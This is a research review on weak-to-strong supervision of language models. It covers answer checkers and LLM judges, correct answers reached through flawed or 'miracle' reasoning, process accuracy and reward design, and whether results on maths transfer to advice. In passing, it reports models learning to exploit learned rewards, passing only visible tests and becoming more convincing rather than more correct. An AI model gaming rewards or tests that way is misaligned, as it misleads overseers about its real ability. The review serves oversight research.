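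In a maths experiment, for example, a judge could grade every solution from the supervisor, student and ceiling model without seeing the reference answers. Experimenters could then compare its verdicts with the checker's to calculate a and b for each model, and calculate PGR from each set of verdicts. If PGR is 0.7 with the judge's verdicts but 0.4 with those of a carefully audited checker, it would be unwise to trust the same judge on a task without a checker. Experimenters should inspect a sample of the disagreements before attributing them to the judge, because some will be the checker's mistakes.

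Good agreement on maths would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that the judge's error rates stay the same on other tasks. Even within one maths dataset, Singh and colleagues found that accuracy fell in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 10.2 points, when judges faced problems that hadn't appeared in their training. To use a judge on essays, experimenters would need people to label a sample of essays from each of the three models.

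## What if the answer is right but the reasoning is wrong?

A right answer is good evidence that a student can solve a problem, but weaker evidence that its reasoning was sound. In one weak-to-strong training set, about a fifth of the right answers came from solutions with at least one wrong step. A checker that compares final answers correctly marks these answers as right, but it can't detect the wrong steps. To count these cases, researchers measure process accuracy, the share of solutions in which every step is correct.

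### How wrong reasoning reaches a right answer

Suppose a shop raises the price of a $50 shirt by 20% and then takes $10 off at the till. The customer pays 50 + 10 − 10 = $50. A student that subtracts the increase and adds the discount calculates 50 − 10 + 10, which is also $50. The two mistakes cancel only because 20% of $50 is $10. For a $100 shirt, the student's method would give $90 instead of the correct $110.

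A single mistake can also go unnoticed if the question asks for only part of the result. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem that asks for the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. A model calculated the sum as 3.318 instead of about 3.847, but the whole-number part is 3 either way.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning into six types. Four annotators examined solutions by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that was rewarded only for right answers during training.

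| What goes wrong | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| The solution skips a necessary condition | It divides by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
| An invalid method happens to work for these numbers | It cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| A pattern from a few cases becomes a general rule | It checks n = 1, 2 and 3, then claims the result for all n | 21 |
| The right result appears from nowhere (a "miracle step") | After some confused working, it writes x = 1003 | 21 |
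| An unproved assumption turns out to be true | It assumes that the largest triangle is equilateral | 18 |
| A mistake doesn't affect the answer | It finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |

These faults aren't equally serious. A teacher might take off one mark for the unchecked division, but after a miracle step, nothing in the text supports the answer.

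Guessing explains some right answers when there are few to choose from, as in a four-option quiz. It is unlikely to explain them on the AIME, where there are a thousand possible answers. Yet Wang and colleagues show a Llama model giving the correct answer to an AIME problem, 245, after seven steps that describe what to calculate without calculating anything.

The model may have remembered the answer. To test for this, Mang and colleagues asked their own model to answer without any working and listed its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was on the list for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. On AIME problems, 64 different random guesses would include the right answer 6.4% of the time. The right answer was on the list for 83% of the problems where the model's solution had contained miracle steps, and 63% of those where it had other faults. This fits with the model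 jumping to an answer it already has, but Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the link to memory is only a correlation. A model might also narrow down the answer by rough estimation.

### Process accuracy in weak-to-strong training data

Yang and colleagues measured process accuracy in their weak-to-strong experiments on GSM8K and MATH. For each supervisor, they compared its set of training solutions with the student's own. GPT-4o graded up to 1,000 randomly chosen solutions from each set and passed only those with no wrong step.

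In each cell of the table, the first percentage is for the supervisor's solutions and the second for the student's own. The last column gives the student's test score after one round of training on each set.

| Dataset and supervisor | Right answers | Process accuracy | Test score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama2-7b | 89.8 / 89.8 | 72.5 / 76.5 | 53.7 / 61.7 |
| GSM8K, Gemma-2b | 88.0 / 88.0 | 73.1 / 73.8 | 42.9 / 59.2 |
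| GSM8K, Mistral-7b | 92.4 / 92.4 | 80.1 / 77.9 | 66.0 / 65.4 |
| MATH, Llama2-7b | 46.1 / 46.1 | 32.0 / 39.2 | 10.8 / 11.8 |
| MATH, Gemma-2b | 30.4 / 31.9 | 26.3 / 29.9 | 14.8 / 13.6 |
| MATH, Mistral-7b | 24.8 / 25.3 | 21.5 / 25.6 | 10.8 / 15.6 |

In the first row, 89.82% of the supervisor's answers were right, but only 72.50% of its solutions had no wrong step. The difference is 17.3 points, so about 19% of the right answers came from flawed reasoning. The share would be higher if some of the solutions with no wrong step had wrong answers.

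One figure in the last row can't be correct, because 25.6% of the student's own solutions had flawless reasoning but only 25.3% had right answers. Grading only a sample of the solutions could explain such a small difference. But even equal figures would be suspicious, because they would mean that almost every right answer to these hard problems had flawless reasoning, which wasn't true even of the easy GSM8K problems. GPT-4o probably graded some wrong solutions as flawless.

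GPT-4o may also have failed some sound solutions, because the prompt told it to look for errors "that led to the incorrect solution" before it had decided whether the solution was incorrect. *DuaShepherd* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports GPT-4o's scores on ProcessBench, which tests whether a grader can find the first wrong step or confirm that there is none. GPT-4o scored 79.2 out of 100 on GSM8K problems and 63.6 on MATH problems. The estimate of one fifth is therefore rough, and the MATH figures are even less reliable.

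Yang and colleagues call it counterintuitive that solutions with relatively low process accuracy trained better students. They suggest that a model learns more easily from solutions it wrote itself, because these are closer to what it would naturally produce. But in five of the six rows, the set with the higher process accuracy trained the better student. The exception is Gemma-2b on MATH, where the difference was only six test questions. Their explanation can't account for this exception, because the supervisor wrote the less accurate solutions.

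With Gemma-2b on GSM8K, the two training sets had the same share of right answers and nearly the same process accuracy, yet the student scored 16 points higher after training on its own solutions than after training on the other set. Something other than correctness, perhaps familiarity or format, must have made the difference.

All these figures describe the training data. Yang and colleagues don't report process accuracy for the trained student's test solutions, so we don't know how much of its measured improvement reflects sound reasoning.

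### Does rewarding answers also improve reasoning?

Well before these experiments, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) compared feedback on final answers with feedback on reasoning steps. It concluded that feedback on final answers produces right answers with little labeling, but that sound steps require feedback on the steps or an approximation of it. It recommends judging outcomes when a reliable and complete measure of them exists, and judging the process otherwise.

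A more optimistic argument comes from Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They point out that sound reasoning should lead to right answers more often than flawed reasoning does, so rewarding right answers should favour it on average. Let q be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning gives a right answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. With GRPO and a large group of attempts, the average weights in the update are

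sound reasoning: (1 − q)(α − β)/σ

flawed reasoning: −q(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as α is larger than β, the first weight is positive and the second is negative.

Suppose that 20% of a student's attempts use sound reasoning, and that sound attempts give the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 30%. Sound attempts then get an average weight of about +0.97 and flawed ones about −0.24, so training pushes towards sound reasoning on average. But 24 of every 42 right answers come from flawed attempts, and each of these gets the same positive weight as a right answer reached by sound reasoning.

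The averages also hide differences between kinds of flawed reasoning. A model that recalls an answer might be right every time, while one that works it out sometimes makes a mistake, so training would favour recall. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail in this way, when a bias from pretraining happens to lead to the right answer.

Rewarding matching answers favors sound reasoning less reliably when a weak supervisor provides the answers. On questions the supervisor gets wrong, sound reasoning goes unrewarded, and only attempts that end in the same wrong answer are rewarded. The rewards still favor sound reasoning overall if the supervisor is right often enough, but nothing guarantees that for hard problems.

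Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers, giving each version up to 1,024 attempts per problem. When only the answer counted, the original model caught up with the trained one and sometimes overtook it. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead on the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The 2025 problems are better evidence because they are newer than the original model. Training made less difference on two easier benchmarks and none on a third that included many physics problems.

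An 8-billion-parameter model graded each solution several times, with manual checks on some of the hardest problems. In a separate training run, the student learned to answer most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but the same grader still flagged flawed reasoning in a substantial share of its correct answers to them. Rewarding correct answers therefore seems to improve reasoning, but more slowly than it improves the answers.

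Mang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and a small model trained on Gemini's scores used the scheme to mark the student's solutions from 0 to 10. Given 1,024 attempts at each problem on the 2024 AIME, a student trained on answers alone got the right answer at least once on 57.9% of the problems, but got it with sound reasoning on only 26.7%. A student trained with the marking schemes reached 83.9% and 62.6%. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 across the test solutions, while mistakes that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, apparently because the student wrote out more of its working.

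Gemini also judged which test solutions were sound, so the student may partly have learned to write solutions that Gemini accepts. But Gemini's verdicts agreed well with those of human experts, who found no sign that it favoured this student. The number of right answers also rose, and counting them doesn't require judging the reasoning.

Rewarding steps doesn't always produce better reasoning. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. They rewarded one version for intermediate results that matched the dataset's worked solution, and another only for the final answer. The version with step rewards gave more right answers, 63.73% against 53.75%. According to the abstract, its reasoning was also more valid, but the paper's results contradict this. On a sample of 45 questions, only 22% of its solutions were logically valid,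 compared with 40% for the version rewarded only for answers. The version with step rewards also wrote much longer solutions. The sample is small, but a model can evidently match the numbers in a worked solution without reasoning soundly.

### Are harder problems the remedy?

Choosing hard problems whose answers nobody could guess doesn't necessarily increase the share of right answers that rest on sound reasoning. It does prevent lucky guesses from a short list and make an accidental right answer less likely on any one problem.

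Suppose a model solves 80% of easy problems by sound reasoning and gets the right answer by luck on 5% of the rest. Per 100 easy problems, it gets 81 right answers, and only one of them is lucky. If it solves 10% of hard problems soundly and is equally lucky on the others, it gets 14.5 right answers per 100, and 4.5 of them (31%) are lucky. The chance of a lucky answer would have to be considerably lower on hard problems to keep the share of right answers that are lucky the same.

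Wang and colleagues found this pattern when people graded solutions step by step. For a 72-billion-parameter maths model, the share of right answers with flawed reasoning rose with the difficulty of the benchmark. General models did worse than maths models on AIME problems. Size alone evidently doesn't solve the problem, since Llama-3.1-70B had a higher share of flawed solutions than a maths model with only 1.5 billion parameters. The graders could ignore minor slips that didn't affect the answer, so trivial mistakes don't explain these results.

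Stronger reasoning models still reach right answers through faulty reasoning, though perhaps less often. Mang and colleagues collected 32 problems on which their small model had found the right answer only in this way. On these, 4 out of 29 solutions were flawed for GPT-5, 8 out of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12 out of 25 for o4-mini. They chose the problems because these invite shortcuts, so the rates would be lower on an ordinary test.

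The best argument for using hard problems is that they can also be new, so a model can't have memorized the answers. Memorized answers are probably the most misleading kind of success. A model could still reach the right answer through an unproved assumption or a pattern that happens to hold. Requiring formal proofs would rule these out too, but only for problems that someone has translated correctly into a formal language.

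### Ability or trust

Whether flawed reasoning matters depends on what the experiment is meant to test. If it tests whether weak supervision brings out an ability the student already has, final answers may be enough. A student that goes from 30% to 60% on new, unguessable problems has become better at solving them, even if it skips some steps. Lucky answers also leave PGR unchanged if all three models are equally likely to guess correctly on the problems they can't solve, for the same reason that equal checker errors do.

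Right answers aren't enough to show that people could trust the student. Without an answer key, people would have to rely on the reasoning or on some other check. A method that works by coincidence will fail on the next problem, as with the $100 shirt. In some tasks, the reasoning is also much of what the user needs. The 2022 study gives the example of a question-answering system whose answers are hard to rely on unless users can see the sources.

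*DuaShepherd* shows that a grader can be good at choosing solutions but poor at finding mistakes in them. Wu and colleagues trained two graders from the same 7-billion-parameter model. One learned from people's labels of individual steps. The other learned from automatic labels, which count a step as good if continuing from it leads to the right final answer. For two of the three models that wrote solutions, the graders were about equally good at choosing the best of 64 solutions to each MATH problem. But on ProcessBench, which tests how well graders find mistakes, the grader trained on human labels scored 57.5 and the other scored only 25.3, because it had learned to recognise solutions that end well. On the two hardest sets of problems, it scored below 10.

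### The cost of grading steps

A program can compare a thousand final answers in seconds, but people need mathematical training and a lot of time to check a thousand solutions. Having a language model check them instead brings back the judge that checkable tasks were meant to avoid, and it may make different errors on the supervisor's solutions than on the student's. Some models are much better judges than GPT-4o. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9 on ProcessBench, compared with GPT-4o's average of 61.9.

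A marking scheme makes the judge's job easier and requires fewer model calls. Mang and colleagues estimate that having Gemini grade every step directly would take about 200 calls per problem, for ten solutions of 20 steps each, while writing a marking scheme takes one. Their small grader was better than two alternatives at spotting flawed solutions with right answers, but 17.6% of the solutions with right answers that it gave full marks were still flawed.

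Changing the numbers in a problem can expose some flawed methods without step-by-step grading. A student that has memorized an answer, or gets the shirt price right by coincidence, will usually fail on a second version, and an ordinary checker can mark both versions. This works only for problems that a program can vary and solve.

For the rest, a reasonable compromise is to check every final answer by program and have people grade the steps in perhaps 100 of each model's solutions that reach the right answer. In the earlier example with scores of 40%, 55% and 70%, PGR was 0.5. If the graders find flawed reasoning in 20% of the supervisor's right answers, 30% of the student's and 10% of the ceiling model's, the process accuracies are 32%, 38.5% and 63%, and PGR falls to 0.21. The student's lead over its supervisor is 15 points when only the answer has to be right, but 6.5 points when the reasoning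 also has to be sound.

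## Do results on checkable tasks carry over to writing and advice?

Nobody appears to have shown that a weak-to-strong method that works on maths or code also works on writing or advice. There is better evidence for a related kind of transfer. Training a model on maths also improves its open-ended conversation, but much less than training it on conversation does.

### A maths problem and a career decision

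Suppose someone asks a model whether to leave a steady job for a start-up. They have $12,000 in savings and spend $2,000 a month. Part of the reply is a calculation that the savings would last six months without income. A program can check that number, but not the rest of the reply.

A good reply to someone deciding whether to leave a job for a start-up might recommend leaving now, recommend waiting until the start-up has funding, or mainly ask questions. Grading against a single reference answer would mark most of these replies wrong. The qualities of a good reply can also conflict, because covering every risk may make the two that matter hard to notice. Unlike the answer to a maths problem, the right balance depends on who is asking. Someone who values security needs different advice from someone who is bored and has no dependants.

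The consequences of advice come too late to serve as a check. If someone takes advice about a start-up and it fails after two years, that doesn't prove the advice was bad, and nobody will know how the other choice would have turned out.

In the meantime, the reader has to go by how convincing the advice sounds. In their experiment, Wen, Zhong and colleagues could tell only from unit tests that the model's programs had become more convincing but not more correct, and there are no such tests for career advice.

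Even careful raters can overlook an error in fluent text. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe a prompt asking for 66 words in support of a petition to save *The Exorcist*. The reference text is about a cancelled television series, but one model's reply praised the "iconic film" and still got a human rating of 4 out of 5. The prompt hadn't mentioned the series, so the raters may have considered this a fair guess.

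Hiring experts doesn't fully solve the problem. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) describes human evaluation of creative writing as expensive, slow and prone to disagreement between raters. *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025) lists originality and emotional resonance among the criteria for such writing. If two editors disagree about whether a story is moving, a better answer key wouldn't settle the disagreement.

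### Predicting which reply people prefer

Burns and colleagues came closest to open-ended text with the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Each item contains a conversation and at least two replies, and the student predicts which reply people preferred. The student doesn't write any text itself, but the ground truth is people's judgement of free text.

Naive fine-tuning usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on this task, and almost never more than 20%, even when the student was only slightly larger than its supervisor. On the yes-or-no language tasks, it often recovered more than 50% of the gap for the largest students. Burns and colleagues list why the results differ as an open question.

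Random disagreement between raters in the test data can't explain the low PGR, because it affects all the models equally and cancels out when PGR is calculated.

Another possibility is that a pretrained model has no ready concept of which reply people would prefer. To make the task more familiar, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to write the replies in the dataset, including the lowest-ranked ones, without showing it the rankings. This raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model got the same preparation. When they also used the correct labels to choose the best point to stop training, PGR reached about 30% to 40%.

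That last step uses an answer key. The preparation may also have given the student outside help, because people or stronger models could have written the replies. Still, the result suggests that the 10% isn't a fixed limit on learning preferences. The AI agents in Anthropic's experiment later reached a PGR of 0.97 on a different set of chat preferences, although one of their methods brought no clear gain in production training.

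A bigger worry for transferring methods is that Burns and colleagues found a different method best for each kind of task. Training the student partly on its own confident predictions worked best on the language tasks, training in stages worked best on chess, and practice in writing replies worked best on chat preferences. Someone who had tested only the language tasks would have picked a method that wasn't the best for chat.

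### Does practice at maths improve conversation?

In *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025) looked for transfer between abilities under weak supervision. They trained student models on eight datasets at once, including maths, planning, fact-checking and science questions, using answers from smaller models. The students' scores on the other tasks hardly changed when the researchers replaced the maths answers with those of an even smaller model, or removed the maths data altogether.

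Zhou and colleagues conclude that the abilities are relatively independent. But the student had weak supervision for each of the other tasks, so transfer from maths was hardly needed. The experiment doesn't test tasks that have no usable supervision of their own, and advice might be one of them. None of the eight datasets involves advice or extended writing.

Other studies train a model on maths alone, though without a weak supervisor. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. One imitated a larger model's correct solutions, and the other learned by reinforcement learning with rewards for right answers. The researchers then tested both on four tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation and following instructions.

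Reinforcement learning raised the average score on these tasks from 45.7% to 53.2%. Imitation lowered it to 21.1% when the larger model's solutions included long reasoning, and to 29.0% when they didn't. Answer format may explain some of this drop, since one score fell as low as 1.7%. The drop is still a concern for weak-to-strong experiments, because naive fine-tuning is also imitation. A student could recover much of the gap in maths while getting worse at other things, and its PGR in maths wouldn't show the decline.

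In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how the choice of training prompts and the source of the reward each affect open-ended conversation. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning, each on 5,000 prompts, and varied the prompts and the reward source separately. The reward came either from a check against a reference answer or from a reward model trained on human preferences. A model judge then compared each trained copy's replies with another model's on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The scores are percentages.

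| Training prompts | Source of reward | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Reference answers | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Reference answers | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

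Training on maths with a checker produced 45% of the gain that chat training produced on AlpacaEval 2, and 71% on Arena-Hard. Chat training produced 93% of the gain that maths training produced on MATH-500, although the student never saw a reference answer. Adding more checkable questions doesn't seem to close the gap in conversation. Other researchers trained a model on 46 times as many questions, with reference answers and from many subjects, and it scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2.

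These chat scores may overstate the chat-trained student's advantage, because it was trained to score highly with a reward model, and a judge that rewards similar qualities would favour it. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked the students in the same order but with a smaller gap. On AlpacaEval 2, it gave the maths-trained student 8.9% and the chat-trained one 21.9%, a gap of 13 points instead of 31. Correcting the Arena-Hard scores for length and formatting didn't change the order either. No people graded the replies, so the study shows which student the model judges rate higher but not which one is more useful.

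The untrained model's 4.3% is also a very low starting point. It was a base model with no training as an assistant, so almost any training might have taught it to give a proper reply. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial control. Its 3-billion-parameter base model averaged 9.6 on five open-ended benchmarks. That average rose to 22.6 after training on maths with a checker, to 31.1 after training on open-ended prompts, and to only 11.0 after training on open-ended prompts with random rewards. The random run used different prompts from the maths run, so the comparison isn't exact, but the maths rewards evidently did more than teach the model to give a proper reply.

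These maths-only experiments tested whether ability transfers, and none used answers from a weak supervisor. A weak supervisor's mistakes might spoil the transfer or make no difference. A weak-to-strong method could also work separately on maths and on advice, even if practice at one doesn't help with the other. To test that, researchers would need a weak supervisor for advice and a way to score the result.

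### What can be checked in free text

Researchers have tried to extend checking to free text by finding parts that can be checked with a program, a reference or a list of criteria. In the career decision example, each kind of check would resolve something but leave much unresolved.

| Kind of check | What it could settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Countable instructions | The reply has fewer than 300 words | Whether those words help |
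| Keywords from a reference text | It mentions savings, rent and the notice period | What it claims about them |
| Individual facts | The savings would last six months | Whether the reply leaves out something important |
| An expert's short answer | It gives the legal notice period correctly | Anything without a single right answer |
| A rubric | It meets each criterion, in a judge's opinion | Whether these are the right criteria |

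Countable instructions are the easiest to check. Jin and colleagues tested critiques on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark whose requirements a program can verify, such as a minimum length or a required word. Meeting these requirements is useful but has little to do with the general quality of the text, so an experimenter who uses only IFEval can miss an improvement. When Jiang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model with a reward model, its Arena-Hard score rose from 37.1% to 53.6%, while its IFEval score went from 69.7% to 69.1%.

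Jiang and colleagues' own method compares a reply with reference texts. A language model first identifies the key points of a reference text and picks out keywords for each one. A program then finds the keywords in the student's reply and calculates, for each key point,

score = length of the longest keyword sequence in the same order in both texts / number of keywords in the text that has more

If the reference mentions savings, rent and the notice period in that order, and the student's answer mentions the notice period, savings and rent, the longest shared sequence is "savings, rent" and the score is 2/3. The program averages the scores for all the key points to get a content score. It gets a style score from small generated checks on length and formatting, and the final reward is the average of the two.

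This reward prevents some cheating. When the researchers ignored the order of the keywords, the model wrote very long replies to include as many as possible, and it averaged 17.8 instead of 31.1 on the open-ended benchmarks. But the program doesn't check what the reply says about the keywords, so "Forget about savings, rent and your notice period and quit today" would get full marks for this key point.

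GPT-4o-mini, rather than an expert, wrote the references. It also chose the keywords and wrote the style checks, so a model has already made judgements before the program runs. Model judges also scored the students on most of the five open-ended benchmarks. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with a weaker model, Llama3-70B-Instruct, lowered the average from 31.1 to 28.9. This suggests an experiment in which a weak supervisor writes the references for a stronger student. The students here were smaller than the models that wrote their references, so this case remains untested.

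A learned scorer can also compare a reply with a reference text. Li and colleagues trained one, the 150-million-parameter PrefBERT, to predict a reply's rating from 1 to 5. It separated the two petition replies far better than ROUGE-L, which measures overlapping word sequences and gave them 0.06 and 0.08. The results for the trained students again depended on the judge. GPT-4 gave average scores within 0.01 of each other to a student trained with PrefBERT and one trained with a larger general reward model, but human evaluators found that the students trained with the larger reward model tended to be wordy.

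For facts, checking one claim at a time works better. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models write short biographies and checked the claims against Wikipedia. To reduce the number of checks, a second model, the critic, picks the claim most likely to be wrong. The critic gets the reward if that claim is false, and the writer gets it otherwise. In eight-sentence biographies by an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of correct claims rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every claim reached 86.7% and needed almost six times as many checks.

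The score measures whether the stated facts are true, but not whether the biography includes the important ones or is clearly written. The model trained with the critic made fewer false claims than the one trained on every claim, but also slightly fewer true ones (24.3 against 25.1 per biography). The researchers used the same fact-checking tool in training and testing, so any kind of error it misses would affect both.

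Using a language model to match answers extends checking to more subjects. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) took college exam questions from at least 48 subjects, including law, psychology and economics, and removed the multiple-choice options. A language model then decided whether the student's final line matched the expert-written answer. This is useful because only 45.4% of these questions, and 60.3% of their maths problems, had single numerical answers that simple rules could check.

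GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct agreed closely on which answers matched, scoring above 0.86 for maths and 0.88 for the other subjects on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is encouraging, but two models can share a mistake, so high agreement doesn't prove accuracy. The matcher can be used in subjects other than maths, but only for questions that already have a right answer, and psychology exam questions are quite unlike a request for help with a difficult colleague.

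A rubric, or list of criteria, can cover qualities that no reference captures. For the career decision, an adviser's rubric might require the reply to ask about dependants and not push the reader towards a choice. *Writer-R1* (2026) describes earlier work that used rubrics to train models on medical and scientific tasks and develops rubrics for open-ended writing, where several qualities interact. A judge still has to decide whether the text meets each criterion, but narrow questions are easier to answer consistently than "Is this good advice?"

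Wu and colleagues add that the number of relevant criteria for such lists may be unlimited, and that the best way to combine them depends on the prompt. In one person's situation, a single missing warning should outweigh ten satisfied criteria. A rubric also isn't always a better training signal than an ordinary reward model. Jiang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model by having GPT-4o-mini tick off a checklist for each reply. The model averaged 28.3 on the open-ended benchmarks, about the same as the 28.8 it reached with an ordinary reward model.

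*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) instead learns a reward that recognises expert writing, so the experts' choices define quality and nobody has to list the criteria. But such a reward is a model's prediction, and a student can learn to exploit it.

### Are checkable tasks the right place to start?

One view is that researchers should develop weak-to-strong methods on checkable tasks because errors are visible there. Using answer keys, researchers found that an overly strict filter can leave a student worse than its supervisor, and hidden tests can show that a student has only learned to pass the visible ones. On essays, researchers could easily mistake the same failures for success. Checking also takes so little work that experimenters can repeat a run with random labels or another family of models, which few could do if experts had to read every output.

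The opposing view is that these tasks select for the cases where oversight is least needed, since anyone who can run a checker on a student's answers doesn't need a weak supervisor to judge them. The selection may also make the methods look more effective than they would be on writing and advice. The agreement filter that Yang, Ma and Liu used on maths works because wrong answers tend to differ, so two models that agree are probably right. Two models asked about the career decision may agree because both give the conventional reply that it depends on the person's finances and goals. The filter would then keep this bland reply and discard a more perceptive one.

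Much of this disagreement comes from treating two kinds of difficult task as one. The question of whether a million-line program is safe to run has a right answer, even if nobody can find it. A maths problem with a hidden answer key is a reasonable, though much easier, model of that situation. The question of whether to leave a job may have no answer that holds for everyone, so hiding an answer key doesn't reproduce the difficulty. Results on checkable tasks are therefore more relevant to overseeing complex code or research than to overseeing advice.

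Within those limits, the first view seems right about where to begin. There is little reason to spend experts' time on a method that can't beat simple controls on maths, unless it is designed specifically for free text, as the practice in writing replies was. But success on maths is weak evidence for success on advice. The best method varied across the three kinds of task that Burns and colleagues tried, and the best method in Anthropic's experiment recovered twice as much of the gap on maths as on code.

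### A mixed design

A reasonable compromise is to develop the method on checkable tasks and then test it, without further changes, on open-ended ones. The experimenters would choose the filters, thresholds, prompts and stopping rule using maths and code tasks, and write them down before looking at any advice. If they adjusted the method after seeing the judges' scores, they could end up fitting it to the judges' tastes.

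Some parts of a method won't carry over directly. For example, an agreement filter compares final answers, so the experimenters would have to decide in advance what counts as agreement between two pieces of advice. If they can't find a sensible definition, they will know before training a student that the method depends on short answers.

For the open-ended test, a weak model would write replies to several hundred requests for advice, and the student would train on those replies. The ceiling model would train on replies by experienced advisers. As a control, another student would train on the weak model's replies paired with the wrong requests. All the models would then reply to new requests.

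For each request, experts would compare a model's reply with a fixed reference reply, without knowing which model wrote it. Suppose that, on 300 requests, they prefer the supervisor's reply to the reference 30% of the time, the student's 45% and the ceiling model's 55%. PGR would be 15/25, or 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.14 if we treat the three scores as independent. At least two experts should read each reply, since a PGR of 0.6 means little if they often disagree. A model judge could extend the test to more requests once the experimenters had measured its errors on each model's replies separately.

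The requests should also contain some facts that a program can check. In the career decision example, the program could check whether a reply correctly says that the savings last six months, and the prompt could include a contract that states the notice period. If experts prefer the student's replies more often after training but those replies get more of these facts wrong, the student has probably become more persuasive rather than more helpful. The experimenters could also plant errors in some well-written replies and count how many the experts notice. If the experts miss most of them, their preferences aren't a safe ground truth for any of the models.

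None of this would show whether people were better off for taking the advice. For some advice, such as how to study for an exam, experimenters could follow up after a few weeks and compare the results of people who received replies from different models. For advice on changing careers, they would have to wait years, and the models would be out of date long before then.
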